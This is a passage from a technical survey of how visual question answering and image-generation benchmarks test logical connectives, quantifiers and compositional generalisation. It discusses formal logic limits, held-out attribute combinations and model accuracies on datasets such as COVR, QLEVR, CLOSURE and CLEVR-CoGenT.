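For a photograph of a man in front of an open fridge, the answer to "Is there beer?" (P) is "yes" and the answer to "Is the man wearing shoes?" (Q) is "no". The question "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" has the form P ∧ ¬Q, so its answer is "yes". Each pair of questions gives ten new questions of this kind, for a total of 1.25 million. A second set of 2.55 million questions also uses captions and lists of objects from the COCO photo collection.

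This is propositional logic, the part of first-order logic that has connectives but no quantifiers or variables. Hob-VL, a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, also uses only propositional logic. The original VQA questions may contain quantifiers, but the formula represents each question as a single letter, which leaves the quantifiers out. This causes problems with negation. Gokhale and colleagues negate "Are all the men wearing ties?" as "Are all the men not wearing ties?" and reverse the answer. If three out of four men wear ties, the answer to the first question is "no", so the answer to the second becomes "yes". Many readers, however, would take the second question to ask whether none of the men is wearing a tie, and would answer "no".

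LXMERT, a leading model of the time, answered 87% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly but only 51% of the composed ones. It could usually answer the component questions, though. When Gokhale and colleagues asked these separately and combined the answers by the correct formula, the result was right 86% of the time on the first set and 74% on the second. Training on composed questions helped a great deal, and their own model reached 82% on the first set and 88% on the second. It is doubtful, however, how much of this improvement came from learning the connectives. When they trained that model on questions with at most one connective, it scored about 85% on new questions of that kind but 66% on questions with several.

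### "Every", "no" and quantifiers inside quantifiers

*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) added quantifiers to questions about photographs by asking about up to five images at once. A program picks a piece of a scene graph, such as a man catching a frisbee and wearing jeans. It then looks for other images with the same piece, and for distractors that differ in one or two details, such as a woman catching a frisbee. It uses these to fill in one of 15 question templates.

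A distractor and the original description must be mutually exclusive. "Woman using phone" can't be a distractor for "woman holding phone", because both can be true. Bogin and colleagues therefore trained one network to predict whether two words exclude each other, and another to detect things the annotators had missed. Crowd workers then checked the development and test questions and still rejected 17% of them, which suggests that it is hard to generate correct reference answers about photographs by program.

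Many COVR questions have a quantifier with a description attached, as in "No boys with large trees behind them are wearing jeans":

¬∃x (Boy(x) ∧ ∃y (Tree(y) ∧ Large(y) ∧ Behind(y, x)) ∧ ∃z (Jeans(z) ∧ Wears(x, z)))

Here all the quantifiers are existential and sit under a single "not", so their order makes no difference. "All men wear jeans" does put "every" over "some":

∀x (Man(x) → ∃y (Jeans(y) ∧ Wears(x, y)))

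But nobody would read this as one pair of jeans worn by all the men, so the sentence hardly tests quantifier order. COVR's most distinctive questions nest one count inside another. One asks whether at least two of the images show exactly two blankets on a bed, so a model has to count the blankets on a bed in each image and then count the images with exactly two.

VisualBERT, a network that Bogin and colleagues trained on COVR, scored 67.6% on the generated questions and 57.9% on the same questions after workers had reworded them in more natural English. People scored 91.9% on a sample of 160. Bogin and colleagues also withheld certain combinations of operations from training to test whether models could still handle them.

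Li and Søgaard (2022), in *QLEVR*, went furthest with quantifiers. They rendered 100,000 scenes of objects on a desk divided into areas, and generated ten questions for each from hand-written templates. The questions use 27 quantifiers, from "some" to "fewer than a third of the", with up to four in one question. One example they give asks whether more than two red balls are smaller than at least three blue balls. If ∃≥3 x means "there are at least three x", the formula is

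∃≥3 x (Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ ∃≥3 y (Blue(y) ∧ Ball(y) ∧ Smaller(x, y)))

This looks thoroughly nested, but QLEVR has only two sizes. One ball is smaller than another exactly when the first is small and the second is large, so the formula falls apart into two separate counts:

∃≥3 x (Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Small(x)) ∧ ∃≥3 y (Blue(y) ∧ Ball(y) ∧ Large(y))

A model could answer correctly without comparing two balls. Questions about "the same size" don't split as cleanly, but their inner count can still take only two values, one for small objects and one for large ones.

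Some of the definitions are debatable as well. Li and Søgaard define "exactly n A are B" to mean that there are n A's in total and all of them are B. "Exactly one cube is red" is then false of the five-object scene because there are two cubes, but most people would call it true because only one of them is red.

The best model, MAC, scored 66.5%. BERT, a language model that never saw the pictures, scored 65.8%. Their scores for individual quantifiers also follow much the same pattern. BERT scored 58.9% on "some" and 70.1% on "at least" a given fraction, while MAC scored 58.7% and 72.0%. The differences between quantifiers therefore probably have more to do with how well the wording predicts the answer than with how hard the reasoning is. Li and Søgaard instead conclude from these differences that "all", "some" and "most" are harder to reason with than quantifiers containing numbers.

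### What first-order logic cannot say

Li and Søgaard define quantifiers as relations between two sets. "All A are B" means that A is contained in B, and "some A are B" means that the two sets overlap. "Most A are B" means that more A's are B than are not:

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

The first two have simple first-order translations. "Most" has no first-order translation that works for scenes of every size, because a formula can refer to only as many objects at once as it has quantifiers nested inside each other.

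No formula in the language of shapes and colours can express "Most squares are green". Suppose a formula has k nested quantifiers, and one scene has k green squares and k red ones, while a second has k + 1 green squares and k red ones. Whenever a quantifier picks out a square in one scene, a square of the same colour can play the same part in the other. If the pick is new, the other scene still has an unused square of that colour, because each colour has at least k squares and there are at most k picks. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both scenes, but "Most squares are green" is false in the first and true in the second. The result still holds if formulas can mention "left of", though the proof is longer.

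The same two scenes show that first-order logic cannot express "There are as many green squares as red ones" either. CLEVR includes questions of this kind, such as "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?". CLEVR therefore goes further than first-order logic in one respect, even though it cannot nest "some" inside "every", so the benchmarks cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

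For scenes of limited size the problem disappears. If a scene has at most ten objects, "Most squares are green" is true exactly when one of these five statements is true, for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4:

at least n + 1 squares are green, and at most n squares are not green

When a scene has only ten objects, "most" can be expressed as a set of first-order statements joined by "or". A test with ten objects therefore cannot show whether a model has a general notion of "most" or a rule that works only for small numbers.

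### Description logic in the kitchen

Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2023), built their questions with description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes of things. It has no variables. ∃hasTaste.Sour is the class of things with at least one sour taste, and ∀hasTaste.Sweet is the class of things whose tastes are all sweet. In first-order logic these are

∃y (hasTaste(x, y) ∧ Sour(y))

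∀y (hasTaste(x, y) → Sweet(y))

where x is the thing being classified. The variable x has no quantifier, because the answer to such a question is the set of objects that fit.

Their program combines up to three logical operators at random and looks up the answer in a hand-built knowledge base about food. It then renders a kitchen with the right objects and some others in it. There are 200,000 questions about 100,000 scenes. One asks which vegetables in the picture have a conical shape, and are rich in iron, or have seeds inside. The program reads the connectives from left to right, so this becomes

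Vegetable(x) ∧ ((Conical(x) ∧ RichIn(x, iron)) ∨ HasSeeds(x))

Iron isn't visible in a picture, so answering a question about a vegetable's iron content requires recognising the vegetable and knowing its nutrients. A wrong answer may come from a failure of recognition, knowledge or logic.

The human scores suggest that knowledge matters a lot. People scored 88.2% on the simplest questions and 65.8% on one of the hardest groups, with three conditions, a negation and a number. After training on LoRA, VisualBERT scored 85.1% on the simplest questions but only 57.8% on the "if … then" ones, where people scored 83.6%. It scored higher than people on several of the easier groups, such as plain negation (80.6% against 78.4%), but it had the advantage of training on the same knowledge base that supplied the answers. InstructBLIP, the best of the vision-language models without such training, averaged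 41.2%.

Gao and colleagues compare LoRA with six earlier datasets and find that none of them contains universal statements. They leave out COVR and QLEVR, which both already included the quantifier "all". They also list CLEVR as having negation, although CLEVR's catalogue of functions doesn't include it.

This is how the six benchmarks compare:

| Benchmark | Connectives | Nested quantifiers | Counting | Relations | Images |
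|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | "and", "or" | "some" within "some" | Yes, and comparing two counts | Position, same attribute | Rendered shapes |
| GQA | "and", "or", some "not" | "some" within "some"; "all the same" | No | Position, actions, comparisons | Photographs |
| VQA-LOL | "and", "or", "not" | None in the formula | None in the formula | None in the formula | Photographs |
| COVR | "and"; negation in "no" | "some" within "every" or "no" | Yes, including counts within counts | Position, actions | Sets of photographs |
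| QLEVR | Negation in "no" and "not all" | Up to four quantifiers | Yes, with fractions and "most" | Position, size | Rendered objects |
| LoRA | "and", "or", "not", "if" | Combinations of up to three operators | "At least" and "at most" | Mostly from the knowledge base | Rendered kitchens |

### How newer models do

Kamali and Kordjamshidi report much higher scores on CLEVR than those of the 2016 systems. InternVL2.5, a general-purpose VLM with no special training for the test, scored 90.25% overall. It scored 98.6% on comparing attributes, where the early systems performed at chance level, but only 74.6% on counting, its weakest category. NePTune uses the same model to judge simple statements about individual objects, and a program combines the results. This raised the counting score to 87.1% and the overall score to 92.65%, but lowered the score on comparing attributes to 91.9%.

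NeSyCoCo and LEFT, which do train on CLEVR, scored 99.7% and 99.5%. Both translate the question into a symbolic form and evaluate it with learned detectors for colours, shapes and relations. Scores this high leave too little room to distinguish good systems. InternVL2.5 is no longer a recent model, so the best VLMs of late 2026 probably score above 90%. A high score is good evidence that a system can handle CLEVR's chains, but not that it can handle questions where "every" takes scope over "some", which CLEVR doesn't test.

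GQA is still used, partly as a source of questions for other experiments. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) used 3,500 GQA questions to study what happens when a VLM gets several questions about an image in one prompt, and rotated the questions through ten orders.

VLMs can still fail on questions with just one quantifier. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tested them on "all" and "some", both with pictures and with text alone. Many scored poorly, often at or below chance, when every object in the scene had the property in question and the right answer was "yes". The same models did well when no object had it, which suggests a bias toward answering "no" to questions about "all". Only the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 were almost perfect throughout, and both are small models, so size alone can't explain the results.

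### Both quantifier orders, in a test of image generators

No VQA benchmark yet seems to sample quantified formulas freely and evaluate them on scenes. The closest is *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026), which tests image-generation models instead. It gives a model a logical constraint in English and checks whether the resulting image satisfies it. It uses CLEVR's shapes, colours and materials, and divides the scene into four regions.

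Their constraints come from 71 templates in nine classes. The simplest concern single objects, such as "A red object is in the scene". Others compare numbers or state conditions on related objects. Two classes cover the two quantifier orders:

- "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it" has the form ∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ Behind(y, x))).
- "Some cyan object is to the right of everything in r1" has the form ∃x (Cyan(x) ∧ ∀y (InR1(y) → RightOf(x, y))), where r1 is one of the regions. The formula leaves out the condition that x and y are different objects.

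Abraham and colleagues write each constraint in answer set programming, a language that allows rules about what must not happen. The first example becomes a rule against any cube with zero spheres behind it. Before using a prompt, they run a program called Clingo to search for an arrangement of three to nine objects that obeys all the rules. If there is none, the prompt is contradictory, and the correct response is an empty scene. They also rule out trivial solutions, so a picture without cubes does not satisfy a constraint on "every cube".

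For the main results, two of the researchers recorded the objects in 3,887 generated images by hand, and the solver checked those records against the constraints. These were the success rates, in per cent:

| Constraint | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini-3-Pro-Image |
|---|---|---|
| All single constraints | 58 | 85 |
| Single objects (range over three classes) | 72–75 | 91–98 |
| Conditions on related objects | 30 | 53 |
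| "Every … some" | 20 | 67 |
| Comparing two counts | 40 | 100 |
| Three constraints at once | 20 | 48 |
| Six constraints at once | 0 | 20 |

A picture also had to contain the right number of objects. Without that requirement, GPT-Image-2's score on single constraints rose from 58% to 83%, which means many of its failures were miscounts. Spelling out the scope of the quantifiers in the prompt barely helped. Gemini-3-Pro-Image recognised 23% of the contradictory prompts as contradictory, and the other models recognised almost none.

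Abraham and colleagues suggest that "every … some" is hard because the relation has to hold for every object that meets the condition. But a model could satisfy both "Every cube has a sphere behind it" and "Some sphere is behind every cube" by placing a single sphere at the back of the scene, since "behind" orders the objects along one line. Logic alone therefore doesn't explain why "every … some" was among the lowest-scoring classes and the opposite order was not. The templates also differ in other ways, and at five prompts per template, the "every … some" class has only 30 prompts.

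All of LogicVal's relations are spatial, so a single relation cannot distinguish the two quantifier orders in cases like this, but a constraint that combines two directions can. Suppose one cube is at the back left, with a sphere just to its right and behind it, and another cube is at the front right, with a second sphere placed in the same way. Every cube then has a sphere to its right and behind it, but no single sphere is to the right of and behind both cubes.

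One comparison in LogicVal is close to VQA. Abraham and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older VLM, to rate how well each picture matched its prompt and to answer simpler questions about it. They measured how often a picture that satisfied the constraint scored higher than one that did not, where 50% is chance. This happened 80% to 92% of the time for pictures from the two weaker generators, which often had missing or deformed objects, but only 54% to 68% of the time for pictures from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Those two generators made subtler mistakes, such as reversing the relation between two well-drawn objects, and GPT-4o mostly missed them.

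## What compositional reasoning is and how new combinations test it

Even a benchmark with suitable formulas may not show how a model arrives at its answers. A network trained on thousands of red cubes may have learned what "red" and "cube" mean and how to combine them, or it may only have learned what red cubes look like. Either way, it will do well on questions about red cubes. Questions about a combination missing from its training data, such as a blue cube, reveal the difference, as long as the data included other blue things and other cubes.

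### The principle and three ways to test it

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) start from this principle in *CREPE*, a benchmark of image captions, but call it "formally vacuous". Even a table that lists a meaning for every combination separately satisfies it, as long as no two words mean the same thing. A test therefore needs to measure a more specific ability that a model should have.

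*A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) traces the debate about neural networks back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that the ability to understand some sentences is connected to the ability to understand others. For example, anyone who understands "the cube is left of the sphere" also understands "the sphere is left of the cube". They thought that neural networks lacked this property. Later researchers have divided this property into three levels, six levels or five types of test, with no agreed list. Three forms matter most for questions about scenes.

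A model generalises systematically when it succeeds on new combinations of parts it learned in other combinations. In Li's example, a model that has seen blue rectangles and green triangles should recognise a blue triangle.

Productivity is the ability to handle combinations of any length, such as "the cube left of the sphere", then "the cube left of the sphere behind the cylinder", and so on. No finite test can cover every length, so researchers measure how accuracy changes as the combinations get longer.

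Consistency across equivalent wordings means giving the same answer to two questions that have the same truth value in every scene. "Is it false that every cube is large?" and "Is some cube not large?" are equivalent:

¬∀x (Cube(x) → Large(x)) is true exactly when ∃x (Cube(x) ∧ ¬Large(x)) is true

In this report's five-object scene, both answers are "yes" because C is a small cube. If a model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, a tester can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the reference answer. But matching answers may both be wrong, so checking consistency alone is not enough.

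Accuracy fell by almost ten points on COVR's reworded questions, which come close to a test of consistency. However, Bogin and colleagues had trained their network only on the generated wording, so the reworded questions also contained unfamiliar phrases. A version given only the text also lost about five points (from 44.8% to 39.9%). The drop therefore reflects both inconsistency and unfamiliar wording.

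### Atoms and compounds

Ma and colleagues define a "new combination" using scene graphs. An atom is a single node in the graph, either an object, an attribute or a relationship. A compound is a basic connection between atoms that either attaches an attribute to an object ("black dog") or links two objects by a relationship ("man hugs child"). In terms of first-order logic, an atom is a predicate, such as Red or Cube, so it is a smaller unit than an atomic fact.

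A training set D consists of images with captions, and a program parses each caption into a graph. An atom or compound counts as seen if it occurs in at least one of these graphs. Every test caption then belongs to one of three groups:

- Seen Compounds: every compound in the caption occurs in D.
- Unseen Compounds: every atom occurs in D, but at least one compound does not.
- Unseen Atoms: at least one atom does not occur in D.

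If the training captions were "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", then "a blue cube" would be an unseen compound and "a green cube" would contain an unseen atom. Only "a blue cube" tests systematic generalisation, because nobody can work out the meaning of "green" from "red" and "blue". The definition covers only pairs and triples of atoms, so "a red cube behind a blue sphere" would count as seen if the training data had another cube behind a sphere.

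The idea of atoms and compounds extends to quantifiers if "every" and "some" are treated as atoms and the nesting of one inside the other as a compound. For a model trained on both words, but never on "some" within the scope of "every", the sentence "Every cube has the same colour as some sphere" would then contain an unseen compound.

Ma and colleagues applied their definitions to models like CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image. Each model had to pick the right caption from a list in which the others were slightly wrong. When the wrong captions differed by a single atom, models trained on the two smaller datasets were 3 to 5 points less accurate on unseen compounds. For models trained on the largest dataset, LAION-400M, the drop was usually over 10 points and reached 12.5. The LAION-400M models were also better overall, so the other models' smaller drops may partly reflect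 that they were weaker to begin with.

Ma and colleagues tested productivity with captions of 4 to 12 atoms. Accuracy was well above chance at 4 atoms and fell steadily as captions grew longer. It came close to chance on the longest captions when one atom was wrong, and dropped below chance when two atoms had swapped places. Human checkers judged only about 70% of the swapped or negated captions to be actually wrong, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the low score. Wrong captions of this kind can also be identified without the image. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and none of them answered questions.

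### From a high score to an ability

The step from a high score to compositional reasoning is an argument, and it needs several premises:

1. The image is needed, so the wording of a question does not give away its answer.
2. The parts must be combined. A model that ignored some of them, or the way they fit together, would often be wrong.
3. The difference between right and wrong answers comes from combining facts, not from seeing them.
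4. The reference answer matches what the English question means.
5. The sampled questions stand for a wider range of questions, including combinations the model has not met.

If all five hold, the model can work out the answers to questions in that range from the questions' parts. The range is never wider than the fragment of logic used to generate the questions.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails when a model can guess the answer "snow" from the question "What covers the ground?" alone. Johnson and colleagues found that the second can fail in questions about position. One question is about a purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, but the picture has only one purple cube in its lower half, so a model can find it by treating "in front of" as "low in the picture" and ignoring the sphere. When they removed all questions of this kind, their best system did significantly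 worse on questions about attributes. The third premise matters most when comparing models, since one may outscore another only because it recognizes small objects better. The fourth fails for questions such as "Are all the men not wearing ties?", which has a different meaning in the benchmark VQA-LOL than it does to most people. Held-out combinations mainly test the fifth.

This conclusion covers only the model's answers. Showing that the model has separate internal representations of "red" and "cube", and a mechanism that combines them, would require evidence from inside the model. Experiments on trained networks have found compositional behaviour and this kind of internal structure one without the other, although researchers who build networks out of separate parts sometimes assume that they occur together.

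A low score shows that a model cannot reason compositionally only if several other conditions hold. The model must be able to see the relevant objects, understand the words and give its answer in a form that the marking program accepts. The reference answers must be right, and nothing else about the questions, such as a 1,900-word prompt, should be the real obstacle. Wording that gives away the answers does not weaken the conclusion, because a model that scores badly despite such help has done even worse. The range of operations tested also matters, because a low average may come from a single weak operation, such as counting.

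### New colours for familiar shapes

The earliest tests with held-out combinations are now mostly of historical interest because they used small networks that researchers trained themselves. Training the networks was also a strength of these tests, because it let the researchers know exactly what each network had seen in training.

Johnson and colleagues made a version of CLEVR called CLEVR-CoGenT, short for Compositional Generalization Test. Condition A limits cubes to four colours (blue, brown, gray and yellow) and cylinders to the other four (cyan, green, purple and red). Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres can have any of the eight colours in both conditions. The researchers trained the networks on A and tested them on both A and B.

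The best network's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. It did about equally well on spheres in both conditions, so it could still recognise the colours. It had apparently learned to associate certain shapes with certain colours. Accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%.

CoGenT restricts which combinations appear in the training pictures, but not in the questions. Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* that a training question can mention a red cube even though no training picture contains one. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, removes each held-out pair from both the pictures and the questions. It has 29 training sets, each of which lacks one pair, such as "rubber cylinder", and contains up to 560,000 questions with their images.

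The "systematicity gap" is the accuracy on questions with the held-out pair minus the accuracy on questions without it. LXMERT, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on each set, generalised to some extent, but its gap levelled off at a loss of 5 to 6 points as training data increased.

The loss was generally smaller when the training data was more varied. CLEVR has two materials and three shapes, which gives only six combinations. For held-out pairs of attributes with six combinations, the loss was 7 to 14 points. For pairs with 16 or 24 combinations, it was usually close to zero. A network that has seen colours on many shapes may be more likely to learn colour and shape separately. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that the most varied pairs always involve colour, so colour itself may be the reason. Still, among pairs that did not involve colour, the loss was also smaller for the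 more varied ones.

### New pairs and new phrases

In CoGenT, the pictures contain the new combinations. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, put them in the questions instead. Their dataset, SQOOP, shows five letters or digits scattered over a small image. A question asks whether one symbol is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there an A left of a B?":

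∃x ∃y (A(x) ∧ B(y) ∧ LeftOf(x, y))

Each question uses a very small fragment of logic, with two existential quantifiers and one relation. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both symbols are always present in the image. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is "no", the image also contains another symbol that A is left of, and another that is left of B. A network therefore can't answer by finding one symbol and checking whether anything lies on the correct side of it.

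In the hardest version, each symbol on the left side of a question has only one partner in training. If A always comes with B, the network can treat "A, B" as one unit and never learn what B contributes. The network might train on a million examples but only 144 different questions, and the test consists of the other 4,896.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared general-purpose networks with neural module networks, which assemble a network for each question from small trainable networks called modules. In the best layout, a separate module handled each of the two symbols, and both fed into a third module for the relation. The network with this layout solved every version of the task. Connecting the same modules in a chain worked less well, so being modular was not enough. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, made almost no errors when all pairs appeared in training. In the hardest version,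 their average error rates were 14% and 35%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In 3 of its 15 runs, MAC's error rate was only about 0.5%, well below its average. In these runs, Bahdanau and colleagues found that one unit focused strongly on the first symbol in the question and another on the second. This evidence about the model's inner workings supports the claim about its behaviour in those runs. The variation between runs also shows that the same design can end up with or without the ability. A test that contained only familiar pairs would probably not have revealed this.

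By 2019, several systems scored 97% to 99% on CLEVR. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these systems could answer new questions built from CLEVR's own phrases, with the same kind of pictures. CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the red cube" only in certain places. For instance, it never uses "and" to join one of these phrases to a position, although it joins two positions that way. CLOSURE has seven tests that put these phrases in new places.

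A question of this kind can be asked about the five-object scene: "What shape is the thing that is right of the green cylinder and the same colour as the small cube?" Only E, the large blue sphere, is right of cylinder D and as blue as cube C, so the answer is "sphere". Apart from the condition that each description fits one object, this uses only "some" and "and". These were the accuracies, in per cent:

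| New combination | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules, correct program | Vector modules, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position phrase inside "same as" | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| "Same as" inside position phrase | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| "Same as" in a comparison | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| "Same as" and position in a comparison | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| "Or" with "same as" | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
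| "Or" with "same as" and position | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| "And" with "same as" and position | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |

The comparison questions have yes/no answers, so MAC's 65% there is not far above guessing. NS-VQA turns the picture into a scene record and the question into a program, then runs the program exactly. It scored poorly because it translated unfamiliar sentences into the wrong programs. Its scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the simpler "or" test.

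The tensor-module results in the third column are the most surprising. Tensor modules are CLEVR's version of a neural module network, with one module for each operation. The researchers gave this network the correct program for every question, so it only had to run familiar modules in a new order. Despite its compositional design, it did worse in six of the seven tests than on similar CLEVR questions. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules passed each other too much information, so they designed "vector modules", which pass on much shorter summaries and did far better. It remained an open question why a tensor-based network had generalised perfectly on SQOOP.

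Training on a few of the new questions helped a lot. After 36 examples of each type, NS-VQA reached its target in six of seven tests. MAC still fell 5 to 20 points short in six tests.

Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, later repeated both kinds of test with transformers. An ordinary transformer scored 97.5% in condition A of CoGenT and 78.9% in condition B. It scored 97.4% on CLEVR but only 57.4% on CLOSURE. A transformer divided into modules, which also received the correct program, scored 95.4% on CLOSURE but was hardly better in condition B (80.1%). Generalising to new phrases and generalising to new-looking objects are evidently separate problems, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

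Yamada and colleagues also wrote 200 new questions about GQA's photographs by combining its existing question types. The ordinary transformer's accuracy fell from 67.6% on the familiar question types to 47.7% on the new questions, and the modular transformer's fell from 65.2% to 53.7%. With only 200 questions, a difference of a few points between the systems could be due to chance, but the drops are too large to be explained that way.

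### New combinations of quantifiers

COVR is the only one of these benchmarks that holds out combinations of quantifiers. Since every COVR question comes with a program, Bogin and colleagues could remove all questions with a certain pair of features from training and test on nothing else. One training set had "all" with simple descriptions ("All birds are black") and "no" with complex ones ("No man that is next to a horse is standing"). The test questions used "all" with complex descriptions, as in "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black":

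∀x ((Mouse(x) ∧ ∃y (MousePad(y) ∧ On(x, y))) → Black(x))

A plain accuracy figure would be hard to interpret, because some types of question are easier than others. Bogin and colleagues therefore calculated

generalisation score = (a_new − a_text) / (a_all − a_text)

Here a_new is the accuracy of the network that never saw such questions in training, and a_text is that of a network that saw only text. The third figure, a_all, comes from a network that trained on the same amount of data with such questions included. A score of 100% means that leaving them out did no harm. Some of the results for VisualBERT, in per cent, were:

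| Left out of training | a_text | a_new | a_all | Generalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" with a complex description | 50.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 | 26 |
| Counting objects with an attribute | 41.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 82 |
| Certain pairs of words | 47.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 93 |
| A fifth of all program structures | 43.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 32 |
| Questions such as "Is the towel pink?" | 49.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | Below 0 |

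Models did well on new pairs of words but poorly on new program structures. Bogin and colleagues suggest that large structures are harder to combine than small ones. If so, models could do poorly on tests of nested logic, but the researchers say it is not yet clear under what conditions models can handle new combinations.

The last row shows why low scores need careful interpretation. A network that answered such yes/no questions at random would get about half of them right, so confusion about colours can't explain a score of 0%. In training, the network had seen questions such as "Is the table dark or tan?", where the answer is a colour. Presumably it also answered the new questions with a colour. That is a failure to generalise, but it doesn't show whether the network could see that the towel was pink.

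VisualBERT also learned a missing skill quickly from examples. It reached a generalisation score of 76% when trained with 250 questions containing "all" and many containing "some" and "no", but only 18% when just 250 questions contained any quantifier.

### How new is a new combination?

Some held-out combinations are much closer to the training data than others. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, measure this with a "compositional similarity index", c. They describe each object by a fixed number of attributes, I, and compare every test object with the most similar training object. The index c is the smallest number of attribute values that the two are allowed to share.

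Suppose objects have a size, a colour and a shape, so I = 3, and the test object is a small blue cube. If the training data contains a small blue sphere, the two objects share two values, as c = 2 requires. If the closest training objects are instead a small red sphere, a large blue cylinder and a large red cube, each shares only one value with the test object, which is possible only if c is 1 or less. At c = 0, a test object may share no values with any training object, so the test is no longer about recombining known parts. At c = 3, every test object has a combination of values that already appeared in training.

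A network can succeed at c = 2 by storing "blue cube" as a single unit and adding "small" to it, so success there is weak evidence that it represents colour and shape separately. At c = 1, the network cannot rely on such a unit, because no training object was both blue and a cube.

Earlier methods trained a separate network for each group of held-out attributes, which quickly came to require a lot of computation. Camposampiero and colleagues remove combinations for all groups of attributes at once, so each network needs training only once. They trained more than 5,000 networks on six image collections, including CLEVR, while keeping the amount and variety of the training data fixed. A network scored a point only when it named every attribute correctly.

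No network generalised at c = 0, and almost all were perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with c. In two of the collections, most networks were perfect when c was between 1 and I but had trouble at c = 1. Two studies that both report results on "unseen combinations" may therefore have run tests of very different difficulty.

The design of the network also affected accuracy. ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 24.7% on the new combinations in CLEVR. A version with a completely separate network for each attribute scored 54.0%, but was several times larger. Camposampiero and colleagues proposed a design that separates only the first layer. It scored 54.3% and added at most 16% to the size. Across all six collections, the design improved accuracy by an average of 23 points.

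The experiment covers a step that must happen before a VQA model can use logic, which is recognising that an unfamiliar object is both blue and a cube. It doesn't cover connectives or quantifiers, because these networks classify images and take no questions as input.

### New objects in questions, with perfect sight as a comparison

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses generated questions to test new combinations of properties. The scenes contain three to six objects and are rendered in three styles. The questions follow CLEVR, with chains of "some" plus counting and comparisons. In one style, CLEVRTex, an object has a shape, a size and a material, which gives 192 possible objects. A fifth of these appeared only in the test. The training scenes used 80% of all possible objects in the "easy" setting,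 40% in the "medium" one and 20% in the "hard" one. Each setting had 40,000 training images with about 42 questions per image.

The main comparison was between two ways of passing an image to the network that answers the questions. DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, produces 256 vectors, one for each patch of the image. An object-centric encoder condenses these into seven vectors, each of which is meant to hold one object or the background. Kapl and colleagues trained a small and a larger transformer on top of each. These were the accuracies on new objects in CLEVRTex, in per cent:

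| Encoder and size of transformer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, small | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects, small | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Patches, larger | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Objects, larger | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Object vectors helped the small transformer in all three settings. For the larger transformer, patches worked better in the easy setting, and the two performed equally well in the hard one. Object vectors also needed fewer images and less computation across all three styles. This supports the idea that dividing a scene into objects makes recombination easier, but it is not a complete solution.

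Kapl and colleagues also trained an "oracle", which received the true attributes of every object instead of an image. With a large enough transformer, it answered almost every question about familiar objects correctly. On new objects in CLEVRTex, it scored nearly 100% after the easy training but struggled to reach 80% after the hard one. Errors in perception cannot explain this drop, because the oracle received no images. The network had not learned to treat the attributes separately, even though it received them separately. The third premise needs this kind of evidence.

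The fewer objects a network saw in training, the better it did on familiar objects and the worse on new ones, so an ordinary test using only familiar objects would have given the wrong impression of these training sets. Variety also mattered more than quantity. Networks trained on about 16,000 images from the easy setting usually did at least as well on new objects as networks trained on all 40,000 from the medium setting. This fits the findings of Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, who used different networks and held out pairs instead of whole objects.

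### When nobody knows the training data

All these results depend on knowing what was in the training data, which hardly anybody knows for a VLM trained on the web. To show that a combination was absent, one would have to search everything the model trained on, including images, captions, synthetic data and later fine-tuning data. Most companies do not release this material.

Ma and colleagues therefore limited their test of unseen compounds to models with public training data, and tested other models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, only for productivity. Even with public data, their program could miss examples because it searched the captions. It would not have counted a photograph of a black dog with the caption "Rex at the beach" as an example of "black dog".

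Kapl and colleagues controlled what their transformers were trained on, but not what DINOv2 had been trained on before. The same problem affects CLEVR-HOPE, where even the version of LXMERT trained from scratch used a pretrained object detector. Earlier training can change the results. Yamada and colleagues replaced their image encoder with one that had also been trained on the photographs in Visual Genome. This raised accuracy in condition B of CoGenT by 6 to 9 points, but accuracy on CLOSURE by less than 5. The photographs may have contained some of the missing combinations, or they may just have made the encoder better at recognising colours and shapes, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

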